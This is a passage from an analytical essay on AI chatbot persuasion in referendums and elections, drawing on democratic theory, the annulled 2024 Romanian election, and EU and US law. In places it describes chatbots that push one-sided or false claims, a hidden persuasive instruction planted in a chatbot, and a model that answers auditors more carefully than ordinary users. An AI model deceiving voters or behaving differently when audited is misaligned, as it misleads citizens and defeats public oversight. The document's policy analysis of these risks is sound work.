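The widow's case is less certain. The company could end the secrecy by telling her that it had guessed her fear from her searches. She might still vote yes, either because the story gave her a good reason or because knowing where a fear comes from does not always make it go away. In the experiment with political advertisements matched to people's personalities, a warning did not remove the matched versions' advantage.

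The philosopher Alan Strudler proposes that an influence is manipulative if it changes someone's behaviour "only because the person is unaware" of how it works. A company could test for this with a randomised experiment in which both groups see its message, but only the treatment group is also told fully how the message works. If the message persuaded only the group that wasn't told, the company would have good evidence that the support it had been winning depended on concealment.

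## Whether a vote swayed by AI persuasion still confers authority

Suppose the county approves the ambulance system by 52% to 48%, and the shopkeeper is one of several hundred yes voters who believed the false claim about heart attacks. Even if none of those votes is valid consent, the county may still have the authority to install the system. The 48% who voted no never consented either, yet most people think a referendum binds them. If a majority can bind people who refused, its authority can't come only from individual consent, so it may survive even if some voters' consent was invalid.

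### Is voting a form of consent?

Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, explains that if authority comes only from personal consent, a legitimate government needs everyone's consent, and one person who refuses makes it illegitimate for all. Locke, Hobbes and Rousseau gave much the same answer to this problem: people who form a community agree to let the majority decide. Simmons thinks the most generous reading is that this agreement binds only the founders. Later generations would have to consent for themselves, which is why all three writers fell back on tacit consent.

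Simmons also denies that people consent by voting. In his strict sense, you consent when you give someone else a right to act where only you are normally free to act, and take on an obligation not to interfere. Nobody can do this unintentionally, and the average voter may go to the polls with "no intention whatsoever of consenting to anything". Voting for a candidate usually shows approval of her, but approval alone, like a favourable answer to a poll, doesn't authorise anything. In a later essay, *Political Obligation and Authority*, Simmons adds that people generally assume they must obey the law whether or not they vote, so voting can't be the source of the obligation.

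He is challenging the authority of whole governments. A yes vote on a specific question looks more like deliberate permission, since the shopkeeper did mean to let the county install the system. But it doesn't explain why the decision binds people who voted no. Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, suggests on Locke's behalf that people give express consent chiefly by seeking to vote. On that reading, a no voter may have accepted majority decisions years ago, when she registered, and a lie in this year's campaign could not undo that. However, few people who register believe they are joining a political society, and Simmons would say they can't join one without knowing it.

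The authority of the result therefore probably depends on some feature of the vote other than consent. Democratic theorists disagree about which feature, and so about what AI persuasion can damage.

### An equal say

A vote may bind the losers because it gives everyone an equal say. Someone on the losing side who ignored the result would be treating her judgement as worth more than her neighbours'. The philosopher Thomas Christiano holds that people should have equal shares of effective political power, and that inequality is defensible only when it gives the less powerful more power than they would otherwise have.

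Christiano (2022), in *Algorithms, Manipulation, and Democracy*, argues that equal votes are not enough. People also need what he calls informational power, which is partly the ability to work out how political decisions affect their interests and their idea of justice. Without that, he writes, having a vote is like having a car without knowing how to use it or where to go. The other part is the ability to spread information, which costs money and so belongs mostly to the better off. People with a lot of both can manipulate people with little of either.

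Christiano illustrates this with a simple model of employers and employees. Employers need to understand law and politics to do their jobs, and they learn more by talking to each other. Employees with simple jobs and no union learn little about politics at work, and the same is true of most of their friends. They are no less intelligent, but they have had less practice in telling good information from bad. A sponsor can therefore gain enough votes to make a misleading message worthwhile even if it persuades only a small fraction of them. He thinks this threatens equality when the same groups are regularly exposed to such messages and can't be blamed for lacking the means to resist.

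This gives the no voters a complaint of their own, although nobody deceived them. If the company could talk to every household and its opponents could afford only a few hundred leaflets, the no voters had less influence than equally counted ballots suggest.

Christiano calls his argument "extremely speculative", and his particular worry about microtargeting looks weaker now, because personal data added very little to persuasion in the large British experiments. His point about money doesn't depend on microtargeting, though. Chatbots could reduce the inequality he describes, because an employee with no lawyer among her friends can ask a chatbot to explain a county contract. That would help her only if the answer wasn't biased towards the company.

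Equality can't fully explain why votes bind people. Estlund (1997), in *The Epistemic Dimension of Democratic Authority*, points out that if fairness were all that mattered, the county could toss a coin. A coin toss gives both sides the same chance, and no sponsor can use persuasion to change the result. Hardly anyone would accept choosing an ambulance system this way, presumably because people expect voters to have some idea of which choice is better.

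### A tendency to decide well

David Estlund, also a philosopher, builds his theory on that expectation, arguing that democratic decisions have authority partly because the procedure tends to produce good ones. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (2009), he compares a vote to a jury trial. A jailer must not free a prisoner because he thinks the jury got it wrong. The verdict binds him even if it was mistaken, but only because trials, with their evidence and cross-examination, are reasonably good at separating the guilty from the innocent. If courts convicted people at random, the jailer would have little reason to respect their verdicts.

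Estlund argues that this arrangement doesn't require anyone's actual consent. If it would be wrong for a person to refuse consent to an authority, that authority binds her as though she had agreed, which he calls normative consent. He thinks it would be wrong to refuse consent to a decent jury system, and also to democratic procedures that do better than chance and whose value people with any reasonable point of view can recognise.

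Estlund also denies that knowing the right answer gives anyone the right to impose it, since others may reasonably doubt that person's expertise. A company that sincerely believes its system will save lives might think a few exaggerations are justified if they lead voters to the right result. On Estlund's view, being right would not entitle the company to decide for voters, and steering them by deception comes close to doing that.

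The best-known argument that voters choose well is a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. It applies to a choice between two options, one of which is correct. If voters decide independently and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as more people vote. Similarly, a coin weighted slightly towards heads may land tails on any one toss, but over thousands of tosses it will almost certainly land heads more often than tails.

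The table gives the probability that the majority is right for three sizes of electorate.

| Each voter's chance of being right | 101 voters | 1,001 voters | 10,001 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 66% | 90% | More than 99.9% |
| 51% | 58% | 74% | 98% |
| 49% | 42% | 26% | 2% |

With 1,001 voters who are each right 52% of the time, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If a misleading campaign lowers each voter's chance to 49%, the majority is right only about 26% of the time, and the county would do better to toss a coin. That three-point drop is close to the 3.2-point average effect that Kalla and Broockman found for ordinary campaign contact in ballot measures. A larger electorate would make the majority even less likely to be right, because each voter is now more likely to be wrong than right.

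Independence is the assumption that most needs defending. It means that knowing one voter got the answer right doesn't help you predict whether another did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) warns that a secret ballot does not guarantee this. Voters who never speak to each other may still have read the same misleading report. They are then likely to make the same mistake, so their errors add up instead of cancelling out.

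A popular chatbot could have this effect even if most people ignored it. The encyclopedia describes a model in which each voter has some chance of copying an opinion leader. Suppose the leader is the chatbot, and each of the 1,001 voters has a one-in-ten chance of adopting its answer. Otherwise they judge for themselves and are right 52% of the time. When the chatbot is right, each voter's overall chance of being right rises to 56.8%, and the majority is almost certain to be right. When it is wrong, each voter's chance falls to 46.8%, and the majority is right only about 2% of the time. The county almost always ends up with the chatbot's answer, although about nine in ten voters formed their own view. If the chatbot is right on about 90% of such questions, the county can't be right much more often than that, however many people vote.

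Tailoring arguments to each voter would not restore independence. The company may give a farmer and a shopkeeper quite different arguments, but it is still pushing both towards a yes vote.

Estlund bases his defense of democracy on discussion rather than on the theorem, because many political choices have more than two options and prejudice can easily make people less accurate than a coin flip on some questions. He asks only that the procedure have a modest tendency to get things right. He also overstates the theorem's power in passing, describing 1,000 voters who are each right 51% of the time as almost certain to reach the right answer. The probability is actually about 74%.

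Because the standard is modest, a county doesn't necessarily lose its authority when voters are misled in one referendum. Much depends on whether we judge county referendums in general, which probably still do better than chance, or only those in which one company runs an unchecked chatbot, which may not. The comparison with trials favours judging the narrower group. Although trials mostly work well, we would not accept a verdict on that ground after learning that one party had been privately messaging the jurors.

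Estlund expects real politics to fall short of ideal discussion, and thinks the remedy may be a second departure that offsets the first. If wealth gives one side too much influence, for example, its opponents may be justified in using methods that ideal discussion would rule out. A residents' group could therefore answer the company's chatbot with a one-sided chatbot of its own. This might restore the result that fair discussion would have produced, provided the two chatbots are about equally effective, but it might also leave voters with two sets of false claims.

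### Reasons that other people can answer

Theorists of deliberative democracy place more weight on discussion. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas holds that citizens partly author the laws that bind them, and Political Science Now's *Why Vote* includes him among theorists who care about how people form their preferences as well as how officials count them. The American philosopher Joshua Cohen, whom Estlund quotes, holds that a decision is legitimate only if people would agree to it through "a free and reasoned consideration of alternatives by equals".

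A chatbot can supply some of this, since it gives reasons and answers objections. But a chatbot instructed to win support for the ambulance system can't be persuaded to change its position. If the shopkeeper raises a decisive objection, it will look for another argument. The company may never hear her objection and the other voters won't, so although she may have reasoned carefully, the county has not reasoned together.

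Altman (2026), in *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, sees this as the main danger to referendums. He is a political scientist who has long defended citizens' initiatives as an outlet for public anger, but he argues that private, personalised messages would replace the shared debate that makes referendums legitimate. He also says such messages are vastly more effective than broadcasts, which goes well beyond what the experiments on tailoring support. His argument about debate doesn't depend on that claim, because people in separate conversations lack a shared debate even when the conversations barely change their views.

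A defender of the county could reply that no electorate has ever reasoned together in the way Cohen describes. Voters have always picked up opinions from sources that not everyone shared, such as family, churches and newspapers. Cohen's test also asks what people *would* agree to, so the result could pass despite the campaign if free and equal discussion would have approved the ambulance system anyway. But this defense brings back the problem with hypothetical consent, because a company could skip the discussion and simply assert how it would have ended. Cohen asks real institutions to mirror the ideal as far as they can, and a campaign that nobody outside the conversation can answer does the opposite.

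### Schumpeter's manufactured will

The economist Joseph Schumpeter thought such hopes were misplaced. In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy*, published in 1942, five years before Bernays's essay, he described the popular will as "largely not a genuine but a manufactured will". He called the ways of producing it "exactly analogous to the ways of commercial advertising", including repeated assertions and appeals to the subconscious. He also argued that the will of the majority is not the will of "the people".

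He concluded that democracy should be understood as a competition for votes among would-be leaders. The winners govern, and voters can replace them later. On this view, manufacturing support for the ambulance system doesn't count against the company's campaign, because every successful campaign manufactures support.

AI persuasion can still damage the real competition that Schumpeter's account requires. If one company owns the chatbot that most voters consult and quietly uses it to favour certain candidates, other candidates may be unable to compete for those votes.

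His account also does little to defend the county's referendum. He wanted voters to choose who governs, but he had little faith in their judgement on particular issues. A follower of Schumpeter would say that authority over ambulances comes from the elected commissioners, and would treat the referendum as a product of the campaign.

It is also doubtful that competition alone gives anyone the right to rule. Schumpeter was mainly describing how democracies work. Simmons objects to any account that bases authority on the public's approval, because a state could then gain authority by misleading or indoctrinating its subjects. A competitive theorist can answer that regular elections let people remove a government that misled them, and that this is worth preserving even if voters are easily led. That is a good reason to accept elected governments, but a much weaker one to accept the result of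 a referendum that was never going to be repeated.

### If persuasion did not change the result

A simpler rule, which doesn't require choosing between these theories, is that a vote loses its authority only if improper persuasion changed the result. If the ambulance system would have won anyway, the false claim didn't change the outcome, and a new vote would waste everyone's time. The rule has to be limited to improper persuasion because honest campaigns also change results, as they are meant to.

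It is hard to find out how the vote would have gone without the chatbot. Say 20,000 people voted, 10,400 for the system and 9,600 against, and 2,000 of them had talked to the company's chatbot. If the conversations raised support among those 2,000 people by 21 points, the upper figure from the earlier reach calculation, they turned 420 no votes into yes votes, and without them the system would have lost by 40. If the effect had faded to 8 points by election day, they changed only 160 votes, and the system would have won anyway. The record of who talked to the chatbot is the same in both cases, the ballot is secret, and the county had no control group, so nobody can establish which figure is correct.

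Even a reliable estimate of how many votes the whole campaign won would not be enough, because the rule concerns only the votes won by improper means. The company could argue that a truthful chatbot would have won the same votes, and the British experiments give that argument some support, since some models became more accurate and stayed about as persuasive. Under the rule, a company that lied would therefore keep its victory if it could have won honestly, and the shopkeeper would have to accept a result obtained by deceiving her.

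The company also holds the conversation logs, and it would have a reason to delete them if challengers had to prove that the deception changed the result. A court could instead ask whether the deception *might* have changed the result, roughly as the Swiss court did for the 2016 tax referendum. But under a standard that low, losers could challenge almost any close vote, since nearly every campaign includes some false claims. The remedy can also be drastic, as when Romania annulled its presidential election. Altman expects doubts about the result to persist whenever the winners used a powerful AI system, even if the vote was technically free and fair.

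On several theories, the rule also uses the wrong test. Suppose officials turn away 100 eligible voters in an election decided by 800 votes. Those voters couldn't have changed the result, but the officials have plainly wronged them. Christiano makes a similar argument about informational power, that unequal conditions set back a person's right to take part as an equal, whichever side wins. Fabienne Peter's *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism* (2008) likewise bases legitimacy on whether the process was politically and epistemically fair, without any independent standard for good outcomes.

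Benn and Lazar's *What's Wrong with Automated Influence* (2021) helps to explain why such an objection doesn't depend on finding a voter whose choice changed. It examines the use of AI and personal data to influence people's behaviour, and argues that complaints about privacy, exploitation and manipulation are stronger when they concern the structure of a society than when they concern one party's treatment of another. If one company can influence every household's decisions, residents can object to that power even in a year when it changes nothing. They could make the same complaint if two rival companies' deceptive chatbots cancelled each other out exactly and left the result of a vote unchanged.

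Still, a justified complaint doesn't automatically cancel the result. The 100 voters deserve an apology and perhaps compensation, but few people would rerun the referendum for them, since that would also set aside 20,000 votes from people who did nothing wrong. The changed-outcome rule is a reasonable guide to when a court should order a new vote, but a bad one for judging whether the campaign treated voters as equals or whether officials should rely on a similar vote next year.

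### Decisions that nobody can undo

Losing voters usually accept a result partly because they can try to reverse it. Estlund wants strong protection for dissent so that the public can "discover and remedy its errors over time". A county can reverse some AI deployment decisions by closing a data centre or, at some expense, rehiring its ambulance dispatchers. But once a company publishes a powerful model for anyone to download, it can't recall the copies.

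The effects of persuasion fade, so a short-lived majority could permanently commit people to a choice that most of them would reject a few weeks later. This is a reason to require more than a bare majority before permitting something irreversible.

In Condorcet's model, requiring 55% of the vote instead of a bare majority blocks nearly all proposals, harmful or beneficial, when the electorate is almost evenly divided. Suppose 1,001 people are voting on whether to allow a harmful release, and a misleading campaign has left each with a 51% chance of voting yes. A bare majority approves the release about 74% of the time, but 55% of voters approve it less than 1% of the time. If the release is instead beneficial, there is no misleading campaign, and each voter has a 52% chance of recognising the benefit, the 55% rule cuts the chance of approval from about 90% to about 3%.

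That may be acceptable when refusal is easy to revisit and approval is not. If voters wrongly reject a safe model, its supporters can come back the next year with better evidence, but wrongly approving a dangerous one may cause harm that no later vote can undo.

The argument is weaker when delay also does permanent harm. A later vote can't help patients who have died waiting for an ambulance, so calling only one option irreversible may overlook the losses from the other. A higher threshold also gives opponents' votes more weight. If approval needs 60%, opponents can win with just over 40%, and AI persuasion becomes more useful to them because they have fewer people to persuade. If approval must be unanimous, a single person who refuses decides for everyone, as Simmons described.

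The effect of a supermajority requirement also depends on which option counts as the status quo. Companies can generally release models now without a public vote, so if changing the law required 60% of the vote, a rule meant to guard against dangerous releases would protect the companies' freedom to make them.

Requiring two ordinary majorities some months apart would avoid part of this problem. Everyone's vote would count equally each time, and a shift in opinion lasting only a few weeks would be unlikely to carry both votes. A company that could afford to run its chatbot continuously could still win twice, and the delay would do some harm whenever the proposal was good.

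### People who had no vote

A larger majority does much less for people outside the electorate. Suppose the county's new system shares ambulances with the county next door and shortens local waits by drawing vehicles away from the neighbours. The neighbours have no say whether the yes vote is 52% or 95%, and a 95% vote may only mean that nearly everyone in the county benefits at their expense. On Healey's account, no majority in the county can waive duties owed to the neighbours.

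The four theories mostly support the conclusion that the arrangement doesn't bind the neighbours, who had no equal say, took no part in the discussion and can't vote the commissioners out. Under Estlund's theory of normative consent, it might still bind them if refusing it would be wrong, but that is hard to argue when nobody in the procedure had a reason to find out what would happen to them. A better remedy would be to give the neighbours a vote, give their representatives a veto, or forbid the county to make the neighbours' service worse.

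Almost every decision affects outsiders, and local government would stop working if everyone affected needed a vote. This usual objection is a good reason to ignore small effects, such as the traffic a new supermarket draws through the next town, but it is a weak reason to exclude outsiders when the decision may determine whether they get an ambulance.

AI companies raise the problem on a much larger scale. *Political Philosophy of Data and AI* (2022) warns against theories that locate all political authority in states while "democratically unauthorised corporations" hold so much power. When a company releases a model worldwide, the people affected include children, people not yet born and citizens of countries whose governments had no part in the decision. A referendum in the company's home country would give some of those affected a say, but it could not authorise the company to impose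 serious risks on the rest, even if the campaign had been completely honest.

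## Laws and procedures meant to protect public approval

On 6 December 2024, two days before the final round of Romania's presidential election, the Constitutional Court annulled the entire election. Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent, had won the first round on 24 November with about 23% of the vote, and the court had already ordered a recount and confirmed the result. It objected to how Georgescu had campaigned online, which makes Romania the clearest case so far of judges setting aside a national vote because of digital persuasion. Most other protections are meant to work before a vote, when they are much less disruptive.

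### Why the Romanian court cancelled the election

The court acted on its own initiative after the authorities declassified intelligence notes on 4 December. *Annulment of the electoral process for the election of the President* (Dobrescu, 2025) sets out its reasons. Online material promoting one candidate lacked the labels that Romanian law requires on election advertising, so voters could not tell that it was advertising. Social media algorithms had given that candidate more exposure than his rivals. He had also declared zero campaign spending, which contradicted the intelligence notes. OSW's *Romania* (2024), an analysis from a Warsaw research centre, quotes the court's finding that he had used "non-transparent" digital technologies and AI.

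The ruling mentions AI, but the court's reasons concerned algorithms, money and missing labels, and it did not find that chatbots had argued with voters. The case is therefore more like Bernays's cigarette march, which had a hidden sponsor, than like the persuasion experiments.

Critics attacked both the procedure and the evidence. Verfassungsblog's *The Second Round that Wasn't* (2024) points out that the same court had refused to annul the first round only four days earlier. Gabriel Elefteriu of the Council on Geostrategy, a British think tank, told Brussels Signal (2025) that the declassified documents contained "no concrete evidence of Russian interference".

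TikTok, where much of the campaign took place, has supplied evidence to both sides. *The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II* (2026), a staff report from the US House Judiciary Committee, accuses European governments of censorship. It draws on documents in which TikTok said it had found no evidence of an alleged network of 25,000 coordinated accounts, according to bne IntelliNews' *US Republicans accuse European Commission of election interference*. But TikTok also disclosed that a seller of fake engagement had used 27,217 accounts to promote Georgescu and AUR, a nationalist party, according to Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok's interference in Romania's cancelled 2024 elections* (2026). These statements could both be true, because TikTok dated the second network to December, after the first round, and such a seller can run thousands of accounts without Russian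 help.

### When a court may cancel a vote

The Council of Europe, an intergovernmental human rights organisation, asked its advisory body on constitutional law, the Venice Commission, when a court may cancel election results. The Commission's *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025) treats cancellation as a last resort. A court must establish serious irregularities from clear facts and show that they may have affected the outcome. The Commission thinks requiring proof that they did would be too demanding. Candidates must have a chance to respond. A court may use classified intelligence only as background, because outsiders cannot check it.

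The Council of Europe's *Conditions and legal standards that could permit a constitutional court to invalidate* (2025) makes clear that the Venice Commission declined to judge the facts of the Romanian case. *Venice Commission*, by the Romanian human rights group APADOR-CH, nevertheless presents the Commission's report as finding that the cancellation of the election violated democratic standards. This overstates the report, though the court's ruling does fit the standards poorly. The Commission lists Romania among the countries that seem to require a court to find that the result was more likely than not affected, and the court did not estimate how many votes the online campaign had changed.

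The vote margins would have supported either conclusion. Georgescu finished almost four percentage points ahead of the third-place candidate, so the campaign would have needed a large effect to put him in the final round. But fewer than 3,000 votes separated second place from third, so even a tiny effect could have changed who faced him.

The Commission also finds it hard to see how the content of a candidate's messages could ever justify cancelling an election, because political claims fall under freedom of expression. Serious enough breaches of the rules on campaign finance and transparency can justify it. If courts treated referendums the same way, the shopkeeper who believed the false claim about heart attacks would have no remedy for the falsehood, but she might have one if the company had hidden its spending on the chatbot. This approach keeps judges from ruling on which political arguments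 are true, but it also lets a sponsor who files its accounts properly mislead people with little risk of having the result cancelled.

Romania voted again in May 2025. The authorities had barred Georgescu from standing. In most of the countries the Commission has surveyed, cancelling an election does not automatically bar a candidate from the new one. George Simion, AUR's leader, won the new first round, and Nicușor Dan, the centrist mayor of Bucharest, beat him in the second with just under 54% of the vote.

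Romania elected a president in the rerun, but the dispute over the cancelled election continued. Dan said in November 2026 that Russian influence had not been the legal ground for the cancellation, according to Nitu (2026), in *Nicușor Dan, despre anularea alegerilor prezidențiale*. On 3 December he said that Georgescu did have connections with Russia, but he gave no details and promised a report (Veridica, *Nicuşor Dan spune că are informaţii despre conexiunile lui Călin Georgescu*). Digi24's *Doi ani de la anularea alegerilor prezidențiale din 2024 și niciun raport* (2026) notes that the report still had not appeared two years after the ruling. Even if the decision drew the world's attention to the risks of digital technology and AI, as the court's president told an audience (Ilie, 2026, *Președinta CCR vorbește despre anularea alegerilor din 2024*), that doesn't give Romanians the evidence.

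Public trust in Dan fell from 47% just after he took office to between 16% and 18% in November 2026, according to OSW's *Prezydentura zawiedzionych nadziei* (2026). The fall sped up after his government collapsed in May 2026 and left the country in a cabinet crisis for almost six months, so it would be wrong to blame the cancelled election.

### What European law restricts

The European Union's regulation on political advertising has applied since October 2025. A political advertisement must carry a label that names its sponsor and the vote it concerns, and a linked notice must give the amount paid and explain any targeting. Sponsors from outside the EU may not buy such advertisements in the three months before a vote. The rules cover referendums and attempts to influence legislation, including at local level. A group in a European county that paid to send texts like those in Knox County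 would probably have to name whoever was funding them.

Online advertisers may use personal data to target political messages only if they collected it from the person concerned, who explicitly agreed to this use. They may not build profiles from sensitive data such as health, religion or political opinions. The company in the ambulance example could not lawfully infer the widow's fear of dying alone from her searches and then target her with a campaign story based on that fear.

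This protects her privacy, but it may not reduce AI persuasion much, because personal data added so little in the British experiments. A generic chatbot that makes many claims about the ambulance system would comply with the strictest part of the regulation. It is also unclear how the labelling rules apply to a conversation in which every voter gets different replies.

Google and Meta responded to the regulation by ending political advertising on their platforms in the EU. That removed many misleading advertisements along with many honest ones. It may also have given an advantage to sponsors who pay influencers without disclosing it, because they never used the official advertising system.

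The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken. The technique must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

The hidden instruction in the recipe chatbot is probably deceptive enough to meet the first condition. Showing that the instruction changed the man's vote would be much harder, given how little effect the hidden remarks about basic income had. Even with that proof, a regulator would have to argue that voting differently is a significant harm. The Act's preamble mentions health and financial interests, which fit a fraud victim better than a voter. A regulator could perhaps point to harm from the ambulance system itself, but then the ban would depend on whether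 the system turned out to be harmful, not on how the company won approval for it.

A second part of the Act applies more directly to political persuasion. It classes AI systems as high-risk if their providers intend them to influence how people vote. These providers must assess and reduce risks, keep logs, test for accuracy and allow human oversight. The duties would address unintended inaccuracies, because providers would have to look for them. An amendment in 2026 postponed the duties to December 2027.

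The word "intend" also limits them. A service that texts voters on behalf of a candidate clearly qualifies. A general chatbot that a resident asks about a data centre probably does not, because its maker built it to answer all kinds of questions. Yet a company's conflict of interest is hardest to detect in a chatbot like this.

### Why American law allows more

American courts have started from the opposite position. In 1976, Massachusetts banned companies from spending money to influence referendums unless the question materially affected their business, and specified that questions about personal income tax did not. Several companies, led by a bank, wanted to campaign against a proposed income tax. In *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down the ban by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that the value of speech to listeners does not depend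 on whether the speaker is a corporation or a person. It added that a company's money might corrupt a candidate, but that a referendum has no officeholder who could repay the company with favours.

Even the Massachusetts law would have let a developer spend freely on a campaign for its own data centre, because the vote would plainly affect its business. *Bellotti* extended that freedom to companies with no direct stake. An American city is therefore unlikely to be able to cap what an AI company spends to win a local vote.

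The majority left room for a different result if evidence showed that corporate spending was overwhelming the other side and undermining democracy. That would be hard to show after 2026, when voters decided against data centres in 40 of 41 local measures despite heavy advertising for them. In dissent, Justice Byron White argued that the state grants companies legal advantages so that they can make money, and does not have to let them turn the resulting wealth into political power. His argument applies even when companies lose the vote, and it resembles Christiano's view that unequal influence wrongs people whatever the result.

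In *Bellotti*, the Supreme Court also accepted that a state may require advertisers to identify themselves so that voters can judge the source. It limited this power in 1995, when it held that Ohio could not fine Margaret McIntyre for handing out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. Courts are more likely to uphold disclosure laws when they apply to organised spending than when they apply to one person's leaflets.

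State laws on AI in politics mostly don't cover text. More than 20 states have passed laws on AI-generated election material, mainly to address deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video of real people. Wisconsin's 2024 law, for example, requires a notice on political audio and video substantially produced by AI, but not on text messages that a chatbot sends to voters.

A 2018 California law comes closer by forbidding anyone to use a bot to influence a vote while deceiving people about whether it is a bot. The law applies to large public websites and apps, and a sponsor can comply by disclosing that the speaker is a machine, without telling residents who is paying for it. The Wisconsin chatbot that called itself a "virtual assistant" would probably satisfy this rule, and so could a chatbot run by a front group.

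### Warnings about persuasion and bias

If the law allows the conversation, a warning might help people resist persuasion. Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested this with 3,208 Americans in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. Before talking to a chatbot that argued against their views, some participants read a short paragraph explaining that language models can sound confident while being wrong, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present only one side.

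Across two experiments, the warning cut the change in people's opinions by 48.1% (uncertainty range 36.8% to 59.5%). The first experiment is more relevant to a vote on a data centre, because participants were asked whether they supported denser housing in their own neighbourhood and where to send a $100 donation. In the second, which covered 15 political topics, also telling some people which side the chatbot would take made no measurable difference.

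When Orchinik and Rand combined their results on the original 100-point scale, the warning reduced persuasion by about 2 points, which sounds smaller than the percentage. They measured opinions right after the conversation, so it is unknown whether someone who read the warning in September would remember it in November.

Suppose the warning halved the effect of the developer's chatbot in the earlier calculation, from 21 points to about 11. With support at 48%, the developer would then need to reach about 18% of voters, instead of 9.5%, to bring support to 50%. That is substantial protection from one paragraph of text, but the developer has no reason to display it, so the warning would have to come from the law, the phone company or the city.

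A warning may also make people resist accurate arguments. Orchinik and Rand found no significant drop in general trust in AI, which is reassuring, but they did not test whether people became better at telling true claims from false ones. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) illustrates the risk with the experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct economic misconceptions. When a short message told some of the 2,144 participants that the chatbot was biased against their party, the corrections worked less well.

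A politician who dislikes accurate information about a data centre could use the same technique by telling supporters that all chatbots are biased. The warning in Orchinik and Rand's study is fairer because it is true of every language model and takes no side. By making a resident more sceptical, it makes a false claim less likely to change her vote. But she doesn't learn from it how much water the data centre will use, so it doesn't correct any mistaken belief she already has.

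### Sponsors, archives and opponents

Sponsor disclosure could have helped Ashley Smith learn who was paying for the texts she received, but only if it named the organisation that supplied the money. A resident would learn almost nothing from "Paid for by Neighbors for Strong Communities", even though it is accurate. The Venice Commission recommends that states require online election advertisements to disclose their sponsor and how they were distributed, and extend similar duties to groups other than parties and candidates.

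A public archive could reveal claims that opponents would otherwise never see. The EU regulation already provides for a public repository of online political advertisements. An archive for chatbots would need to include the sponsor's instructions to the model and a sample of conversations, with personal details removed. The conversations would be needed because the models in the experiments made false claims that nobody had asked for.

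A modest sample would catch common errors. If a developer's chatbot promises 2,000 permanent jobs in 2% of its conversations, a random sample of 200 has about a 98% chance of including the promise. If the chatbot makes the promise in only one conversation in 1,000, the chance is only about 18%, but then few voters have heard it. The city would have to draw the sample itself, so that the developer couldn't pick its best conversations, and publish it while people could still change their minds. Swiss law allows 30 days for campaign finance, and a similar period might work here, with weekly updates as the vote approached.

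Publishing the conversations could expose what residents tell a chatbot about their debts or health. A city could release only the chatbot's side, but its replies often repeat what the person said. Some people will also talk less freely if they know an official may read the exchange. Still, a campaign has little right to keep its arguments secret from the town it is trying to persuade.

An archive doesn't help opponents who can't afford to answer. The Venice Commission has called for all parties and candidates to have minimum access to online services and AI tools. In a referendum, a city could fund a chatbot for each side, or offer a single public chatbot that presents both cases and cites the planning documents.

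American law limits how a city could do this. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down an Arizona scheme that gave publicly funded candidates more money when their privately funded rivals spent more, because it penalised the rivals for speaking. A city would be safer giving both sides a fixed amount from the start. That amount might be tiny compared with a developer's budget, but a chatbot conversation costs so little that a small grant could pay for one with every resident who wanted it, though it could not make residents interested.

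### Auditing the chatbot

When voters consult a general chatbot, there may be no advertisement to label or archive. An auditor can instead ask it the same questions many times, changing one detail, such as the user's party or which company would use the data centre, and compare the answers. Princeton researchers used this method to test ChatGPT's memory before the midterms and detected a tilt far too small for any single user to notice.

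Auditors can also measure persuasion directly. Chen and colleagues found in their tests that companies' models differed in how far they moved opinion, so a regulator could at least repeat such a test whenever a company updates its model. An update can make a model more persuasive and less accurate, as happened with GPT-4o.

It is harder to say what effect a chatbot should be required to have on its users' opinions. A chatbot that never changed anyone's mind could not correct a resident's false belief about her water supply. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) try to separate beneficial from harmful influence by comparing it with the effect of deliberative polls, in which a sample of ordinary people study balanced material and discuss an issue before giving their opinions. If a chatbot moves its users' opinions in the same direction as the polls do, they treat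 that as evidence that its influence is beneficial.

This standard is better than asking the company, and it avoids having a regulator decide which policy is right. But a chatbot could move people in the right direction for bad reasons. A false story about a drained well might turn residents against a data centre that careful discussion would also have led them to reject. An audit would therefore need to check accuracy as well as direction. For a town's own vote, someone would also have to hold the deliberation first, because nobody knows in advance how informed residents of Janesville would judge a particular project.

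A company might also recognise the auditor's questions and answer them more carefully than it answers the public's. Using real people's accounts, as the Princeton researchers did, makes this harder. Auditors who can see the company's instructions and training records could find things that no set of questions would reveal, but companies rarely have to give them this access.

### Citizens' assemblies and the AI that runs them

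A citizens' assembly is a group of people chosen largely at random to reflect the wider population, who hear evidence, discuss it and make a recommendation. Ireland held one before its 2018 referendum on abortion. Ninety-nine citizens and a judge met over several weekends, heard from doctors, lawyers and campaigners on both sides, and recommended changing the constitution. In the referendum, 66% of voters approved the change.

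An assembly of residents restores some of the shared discussion that is lost when people talk privately with chatbots. Before a vote on a data centre, 50 residents could question the developer in public and send every household a short summary of their findings. A developer that told one resident to expect 2,000 jobs and another to expect little traffic would have to give the assembly a single answer.

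The other voters, however, receive the assembly's conclusion without deliberating themselves, and may trust it for the same reason that Bernays's customers trusted a doctor. If most of them follow the assembly, they will repeat its mistakes, much as people who followed a popular chatbot would repeat the chatbot's. But residents can watch the assembly work and see who gave it evidence, which they can't do with a chatbot. A statement that includes the minority's reasons would also give voters arguments to judge for themselves.

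Voters do not always follow the recommendations of a citizens' assembly. In 2004, an assembly in British Columbia, Canada, recommended a new voting system. Nearly 58% of voters supported it in a referendum the next year, short of the 60% required, and only 39% supported it in a second referendum in 2009. An assembly's recommendation is not a substitute for a public vote, and it may influence voters less as they forget how the assembly reached it.

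A small assembly is also an attractive target for persuasion. A developer that must persuade thousands of voters to win a referendum might need to persuade only 26 members of a 50-person assembly to win a recommendation. If the members' names are public, the developer can concentrate its effort on them. Members who go home each evening may also ask a chatbot about what they heard that day.

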